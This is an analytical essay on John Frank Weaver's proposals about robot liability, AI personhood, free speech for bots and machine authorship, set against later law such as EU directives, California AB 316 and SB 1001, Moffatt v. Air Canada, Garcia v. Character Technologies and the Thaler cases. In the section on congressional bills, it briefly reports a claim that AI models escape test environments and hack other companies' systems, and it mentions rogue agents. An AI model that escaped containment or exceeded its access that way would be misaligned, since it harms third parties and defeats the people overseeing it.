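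Weaver could have avoided the conflict by letting people sue the drone as well as the retailer, just as victims of a careless courier can already sue both the courier and the employer. The drone's insurance policy would be an extra source of money for victims, and the retailer would still have a reason to choose safe machines. But liability would no longer stop with the drone, and Weaver would lose his argument that owners will buy more machines if the law shields them from liability.

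### The deer and the robot's fault

The Atlantic discussed the column in an article that Quartz republished. Weaver gave the magazine the hard case of a robotic car that swerves to avoid a deer and hits another car. He argued that if the car did what a good human driver would have done, the car itself should be liable, and its own insurance, not its manufacturer, should pay for the damage. The article was sympathetic, and asked what company would accept responsibility for every ticket and accident involving 100,000 cars.

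Brian Sherwood Jones, a design consultant, objected that it is "nonsense" to call an accident the robot's fault. He argued that there will be "mass evasion of responsibility" if the law does not assign liability to people.

Weaver's plan works best for accidents like the one he chose, which perhaps nobody could have prevented. Under ordinary law, a driver who swerved sensibly might owe nothing, and the people in the other car could go uncompensated. Jones's objection is much stronger when somebody could have prevented the accident. If the car swerved badly because its engineers had hardly tested it around animals, making the car liable would leave an insurer to pay and put less pressure on the manufacturer. The insurer could raise its prices or try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but Weaver does not provide for either in his column.

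The article also suggested that Google might run a fleet of very safe cars instead of selling them, which is closer to what happened. Driverless cars still work mostly as taxis, and companies such as Waymo have accepted a risk that the article said might deter them. Weaver's claim that protection from lawsuits would persuade ordinary people to buy the cars is therefore still largely untested.

Weaver had addressed the manufacturer's responsibility six months before the personhood column, in *Should AI Makers Be Legally Responsible for Emotionally Manipulating Customers?*, published on 20 January 2014. He begins with empathy, which he thinks is so strong that people will treat objects as people if they can interact with them that way. One of his examples is EmoSPARK, a console whose makers were then raising money online and advertised it as "committed to your happiness". If such a device manipulated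 its owner, the cause might well be the company's own design choice. Making the robot alone liable suits that kind of harm badly. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued companies and people over her son's death, rather than the chatbot.

### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament considered a similar idea in a February 2017 resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to study options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a long-term legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. As "electronic persons", these robots would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament declared that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm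 they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

The European Union instead extended manufacturers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

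A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents, and questions about who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The new product rules may not cover such cases. The debate in Europe is now about how to divide responsibility among companies, and electronic persons are no longer part of it.

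### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

A small Canadian case tested an idea close to making the robot itself liable, but without the insurance. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after their grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested they could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told them this was not allowed. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the $880 price difference.

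Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called that "a remarkable submission", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and it ruled for Moffatt in February 2024.

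The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows the problem with giving the drone two roles. If the chatbot was the airline's agent, as Weaver wanted delivery drones to be for retailers, Air Canada was liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. If the chatbot itself was liable, Moffatt would have had to collect from a program with no money or insurance. Weaver's compulsory insurance would have covered the payment, but it is hard to see why an insurer should refund a customer when the airline kept the fare.

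California has gone further and barred the argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It is unrelated to the vetoed 2023 bill of the same number. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still use other defences, including evidence about causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

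AB 316 rejects Weaver's idea that a machine can be blamed, but it doesn't make every owner liable. California's general rule still holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so an owner who took proper care may still win. That agrees with the more modest version of Weaver's plan. But if the hypothetical drone had no defect and fell in California though no one had been careless, the pedestrian would get nothing under AB 316, whereas Weaver's insurance would pay $100,000.

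### State bans and the bills in Congress

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying personhood to AI, which rules out the status Weaver wanted. All three laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) makes a left-wing case for denying robots personhood, arguing that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability. Weaver proposed far fewer rights than corporations have, but a law that protected every owner from lawsuits would deserve the criticism. Although the bans would stop a pedestrian from suing a drone as a person, a legislature could still require the drone's owner to insure it.

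*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say that American law may not cover AI agents that go rogue. Weaver noticed this gap in 2014, in cases where a machine causes harm and the victim can't point to a careless person. Announcing the SAFE AI Act, a proposed law on advanced AI, Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

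The act would fill the gap by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It was still a discussion draft when that article reported on it on 4 December 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems, including for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

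The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill under which victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would presumably not cover a single injury from a delivery drone. For the harms it does cover, the company that can change the model would pay, which gives that company a better reason to take care than Weaver's plan would. But a developer could also run out of money after a catastrophe, so compulsory insurance would be useful, with the developer rather than the machine as the policyholder.

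## Speech and authorship by machines

### The bot that threatened a fashion event

Weaver designed his liability plan mainly for machines that crash, deliver the wrong thing or look after children badly, but a program can also do harm with words. Slate published his column *Who's Responsible When a Twitter Bot Sends a Threatening Tweet?* on 25 February 2015, about a Dutch case from that month. Jeffrey van der Goot of Amsterdam owned a Twitter bot that assembled new sentences from his old tweets. While exchanging messages with another bot, it tweeted "I seriously want to kill people" about a fashion event in the city. Police questioned van der Goot and, by his account, told him he was responsible because the bot was in his name and used his words. Motherboard reported that a designer known as Wxcafe had built the bot for him, and that van der Goot took it down when the police asked.

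Weaver considered how American law would treat the tweet. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover "true threats", in which a speaker seriously expresses an intent to commit unlawful violence. Weaver doubted that the tweet was a true threat, because a true threat requires intent and the bot generated its tweets at random. If it was not, nobody had committed a crime, and American police could not have made van der Goot delete it.

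He also relied on a sentence from Virginia v. Black, a 2003 Supreme Court case about cross burning, and took it to mean that a threat must be likely to make people fear bodily harm. In that sentence, the Court actually said that a state may choose to ban only the most frightening kinds of intimidation, though his doubt about the bot still holds without it.

Weaver then concluded that even if the tweet were a true threat, the law would have nobody to punish. Laws against threats and harassment assume that only humans can write, so they apply only to people. He feared that a stalker could build a program to harass a victim "with apparent impunity".

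Weaver modeled his remedy on driverless-car laws in California, Nevada and Florida, which named the person who turns on the car as its operator. He suggested that legislators could pass similar laws for autonomous writing and decide whether the bot's owner, user or creator should be liable. Apart from a closing joke that the bot might want to take the blame, he now considered only humans for liability, quietly departing from his plan of the previous July, in which the machine and its insurance would be responsible for harm.

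### Whether the stalker is already liable

The loophole is smaller than Weaver thought, because people can commit crimes with tools. Someone who programs a phone to ring a former partner all night has harassed that person, even if the programmer is asleep when the calls go out. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), according to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, Billy Counterman sent a singer he had never met hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, and opened a new account each time she blocked him. Colorado charged him under a law against repeatedly making "any form of communication" that causes serious emotional distress. If Counterman had written a program to open the accounts and send the messages, the law would probably still have applied to him.

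The Supreme Court set aside his conviction for a different reason. Colorado had shown only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The court held that the state must also show recklessness, meaning the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. It does not have to prove that he wanted to threaten anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have left open whether recklessness is enough for a single threatening statement, but she agreed it was enough for stalking through repeated, unwanted contact.

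Someone who builds a bot to frighten a particular person easily meets this standard. An owner who learns that a bot has been sending threats and leaves it running probably does too. Van der Goot probably doesn't meet it if the tweet surprised him. Bot designers can reduce the risk. Darius Kazemi, for example, told Motherboard that he keeps a list of hateful terms his bots never use. But a designer who never thought about the danger is careless rather than reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

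A gap therefore remains when nobody expected the threat. Calo (2015) discussed the same Dutch case in *For Whom the Bell Trolls* and noted that a death threat is just as scary with no human behind it. Calo suggested measures such as bot registries, which would let people check whether a person had written a comment. Weaver's remedy would not fully close the gap either. After *Counterman*, a legislature cannot make an owner guilty of a criminal threat merely for owning the bot. It could require owners to take a bot down after a warning, and an owner who ignored the warning would then know the risk.

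### Four ways to treat AI speech

Weaver's doubts about punishing the Dutch bot came from a broader belief that the First Amendment protects machine speech. He had argued for this in a Slate column of 15 May 2014, *Robots Deserve First Amendment Protection*, and did so again at length in a column of 16 January 2018, which his law firm republished as *Why Robots Deserve Free Speech Rights* (2018). By then the best-known bots were the Russian ones that had flooded Twitter and Facebook before the 2016 election, and some writers wanted to silence them. Weaver defined AI speech as anything a machine or program creates autonomously, and compared four ways of applying the First Amendment to it.

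The government could treat AI speech as unprotected and ban it at will. Weaver objects that platforms with hundreds of millions of accounts could hardly find every bot. He also cites the law professor Tim Wu for the view that the First Amendment is chiefly concerned with listeners, who would lose material they find worthwhile. The argument about listeners is much stronger, since a ban can be impractical and still be constitutional.

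Courts could instead treat everything a program produces as its programmer's speech. Weaver thinks this misdescribes the technology. Microsoft built Tay, a Twitter bot, to write like a teenage girl, and shut it down in less than 24 hours because it had learned racism and anti-Semitism from other users. His other example is the Amsterdam bot. In 2015 he distinguished its owner, van der Goot, who supplied the words, from its designer, Wxcafe, who supplied the program. By 2018 he had merged them into a single "programmer". The 2015 version supports his argument better, because with two people involved it is unclear whose speech the tweet would have been.

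Still, a program's output may be a person's speech even when it surprises the programmer. An essay on bots from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that bots often carry the speech of real people, processed through a program. A poet who writes software to shuffle lines of verse cannot predict the result but may well want to publish it.

Weaver rejects a compromise that would protect AI speech only when it represents what the programmer would say, because courts often could not tell whether it does. Many programmers are anonymous, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has many programmers. In *Applying the First Amendment to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he adds the example of a bot that imitated Donald Trump's tweets. Its programmer was not expressing his own politics, but Weaver thinks the satire still deserves protection.

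Weaver prefers the remaining option, which is to protect AI speech on the same terms as human speech. He relies on the text of the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and does not say whose. But the text supports him less than he suggests, because the same sentence also protects "the right of the people" to assemble and petition. That could mean that only those rights are limited to people, or that the drafters had people in mind throughout. Weaver concedes in *Applying the First Amendment* that his reading is controversial.

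Weaver also calls full protection the easiest option to enforce, because the government would treat bots as it treats people. But many speech rules depend on what the speaker knew or intended. A court cannot ask whether van der Goot's bot consciously disregarded a risk, so it would have to look for a responsible person, the inquiry Weaver hoped to avoid.

### Protecting listeners without giving machines rights

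Weaver's strongest argument is that censoring an AI program can deprive readers of something valuable, whether or not the program has any rights. He asks whether the government could stop a program from publishing if it analysed public documents and exposed a president's doubtful finances. The subtitle of the 2018 column, "It's not about protecting them. It's about protecting us", makes the same point.

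Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski develop this argument in *Siri-ously 2.0*, which the law professor Ann Bartow reviewed for Jotwell. They find that First Amendment doctrine depends surprisingly little on whether a speaker is human. Courts ask instead whether the speech is useful to listeners and whether the government can be trusted to restrict it. People may need to be present only in the background, as beneficiaries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) likewise writes that limits on AI may raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers or audiences.

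This approach gives the same answer as Weaver's in most cases. If a state banned AI programs from criticising its governor, readers could object on their own behalf because they would lose the criticism. The two approaches differ when no person is listening. Suppose a state limited the messages that two bots could exchange on a server nobody reads. This would be a loss only under a theory that gives the bots rights of their own, and Weaver's columns don't explain why it would be one.

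Other scholars would protect less machine speech. Lessig (2022), in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, argues that the amendment should not cover sufficiently sophisticated machine speech. That would remove protection from the programs people are most likely to want to hear from, unless listeners' rights protected that speech instead.

### California's bot bill

In January 2018 Weaver knew of no serious bill to ban bot speech. Within months California was considering Senate Bill 1001, which would make some bots identify themselves. Weaver supported the bill in *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018), an article in a robotics law journal, but still insisted that bots have free speech.

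Under Weaver's theory, requiring a bot to identify itself may conflict with protections for anonymous speech. The Supreme Court protects such speech, and James Madison, who wrote the First Amendment, helped write the Federalist Papers anonymously. If bots have the same rights as people, the requirement resembles making a pamphleteer sign a pamphlet. Weaver therefore asks whether the state has a good enough reason to impose it.

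Weaver thought the original bill would have failed in court. It covered any bot used to mislead people about being artificial, including bots made for jokes or art. The amended bill covered only deception meant to sell something or influence a vote. Because it singled out certain content, Weaver expected courts to apply "exacting scrutiny", which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. He thought the amended bill would meet that standard. The Supreme Court had upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, partly because such rules do not stop anyone from speaking, and protecting an election from foreign bots seemed to him at least as important.

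The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the bill would unmask the people behind the bots. Weaver replied that those people could still post the same messages through anonymous accounts. His answer is fair for the label itself, since "this is a bot" does not reveal a name. A theory of free speech based on listeners justifies the label more simply, because the label informs listeners and a bot would have no right to anonymity. Pasquale (2018), in *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression*, also considers disclosure rules constitutional even if free speech protection extends to bots.

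Weaver's main complaint was that the legislature had removed a provision requiring online platforms to let users report suspected bots. Platforms would have had 72 hours to investigate and decide whether to label or remove the account. Weaver called the removal a mistake because platforms are best placed to act and the state has few resources for enforcement. He wrote that the legislature could allow 96 or 120 hours if 72 was too short. It could also let platforms suspend accounts if they would otherwise remove too many real people, and a suspended person could contact the platform to correct the error.

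These changes would make hasty decisions less likely but would not change the platforms' incentives. The Knight essay compares the deleted rule to American copyright law, under which platforms often take down lawful material because that costs less than checking each complaint. People could report opponents as bots to silence them. Software that looks for unusual typing might also flag disabled users who dictate their posts. A suspended person would probably have to prove their identity to the platform, which raises the worry about anonymity again. A longer deadline would not solve these problems, and a suspension in the last week of an election campaign could be as damaging as removal. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Weaver's January column, which said the goal should not be to pressure companies to eliminate bots.

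### The law as enacted and its successors

Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill in September 2018, before Weaver's article appeared, and it took effect on 1 July 2019 without the 72-hour rule. It covers accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, on platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. The person using the bot breaks the law only if they intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a sale or a vote. The Knight essay praises this narrow scope but doubts that the law will stop foreign operators, who were much of the reason Weaver supported it.

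Later laws cover chatbots, and most do not require proof of intent to deceive. Maine's 2025 law requires a business to disclose that it is using a chatbot if a reasonable consumer might mistake it for a human. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, to disclose that they are not human and to repeat the notice at least every three hours during long conversations. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. It also requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks.

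These laws put the duty on the company that runs the chatbot. Because the company knows it is running a chatbot, nobody has to guess which accounts are human. This avoids most of the problems with Weaver's reporting scheme.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Disclosure does little for someone who becomes attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is artificial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character caused his death. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the lawsuit.

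In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive that output. Weaver's four options do not consider the listeners separately from the machine in this way.

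The free speech group FIRE objected to the ruling, calling the judge's analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The page also notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. No appeals court reviewed the ruling before the case ended. Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge then dismissed the case, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026).

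The settlement did not resolve whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if it does, most injury claims would fail unless the victim could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. This creates a conflict between two of Weaver's proposals. His compulsory insurance pays only when a machine is liable, so strong protection for its speech could leave an injured user without compensation. Human speakers have much the same protection, but chatbots can hold private conversations with millions of people at once.

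### Machines as authors and inventors

In a July 2014 Slate column, Weaver asked who should own the valuable work that programs produce. American law recognised only human beings as authors and inventors, so he expected machines' work to enter the public domain, where anyone could use it free. To encourage people to build creative machines, he wanted Congress to recognise the machines as authors and inventors but give the rights to the machine's inventor, perhaps for ten years. He saw little need for full protection, which rewards the time people invest, because a machine could write 500 novels in a morning.

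| Kind of protection | Who holds it at first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver's proposal | The machine's inventor | Perhaps 10 years |
| US copyright, individual author | The author | The author's life plus 70 years |
| US copyright, work made for hire | The employer or commissioning party | 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter |
| US patent on an invention | The inventor | Generally 20 years from filing |
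| UK copyright, computer-generated work with no human author | The person who made the necessary arrangements | 50 years from the end of the year of creation |

A legislature can protect machine-generated works without calling the machine an author. British law has done so since 1988 by treating the person who made the arrangements for the work as its author. Weaver's plan also gives the rights to a human being, so naming the machine as an author adds very little. The British protection lasts five times as long as the protection he proposes, but in December 2024 the government consulted on whether to abolish it.

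The two plans may also reward different people. If a novelist uses a company's AI model to produce a story, the British rule might favour the novelist, who arranged for the story to be made, while Weaver's would favour whoever invented the model. Weaver's plan made some sense in 2014, when the builder of a creative program was often the person running it. Now it would give a few AI companies rights over work that their customers asked for and paid for.

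A short term of protection also works better for novels than for inventions. A machine producing 500 novels every day would have about 1.8 million under protection after ten years, but copyright only forbids copying, so a human novelist who had never seen them could ignore them. A patent can stop someone who reached the same invention independently. Half a million machine-made patents could block human inventors for the whole ten years, and Weaver proposes no separate rule for such patents.

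Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has tested existing law in both fields. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the federal appeals court for patents held that an inventor must be human, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2023.

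Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his systems as its author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but the court pointed out that the Act bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. Companies can count as authors of their employees' work, but the court held that a human must have created the work. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, so both rulings stand.

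The Copyright Office reached a similar view in its January 2025 report on AI and copyright. People can own what they contribute to a work made with AI, such as their own text, a creative arrangement of the output or substantial changes to it. Prompts alone generally do not give them enough control over the output to own it. The office saw no need for new legislation and was not persuaded by the case for a special right in AI-generated material. Weaver's incentive also looks less necessary than it did in 2014, since companies have built writing and painting machines without it and make money by charging people to use them.

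Weaver was right that the change he wanted would have to come from Congress. Even a new law might not be enough, because the Constitution allows Congress to grant these rights to "Authors and Inventors", and the court in Thaler v. Perlmutter did not decide whether those words include machines.
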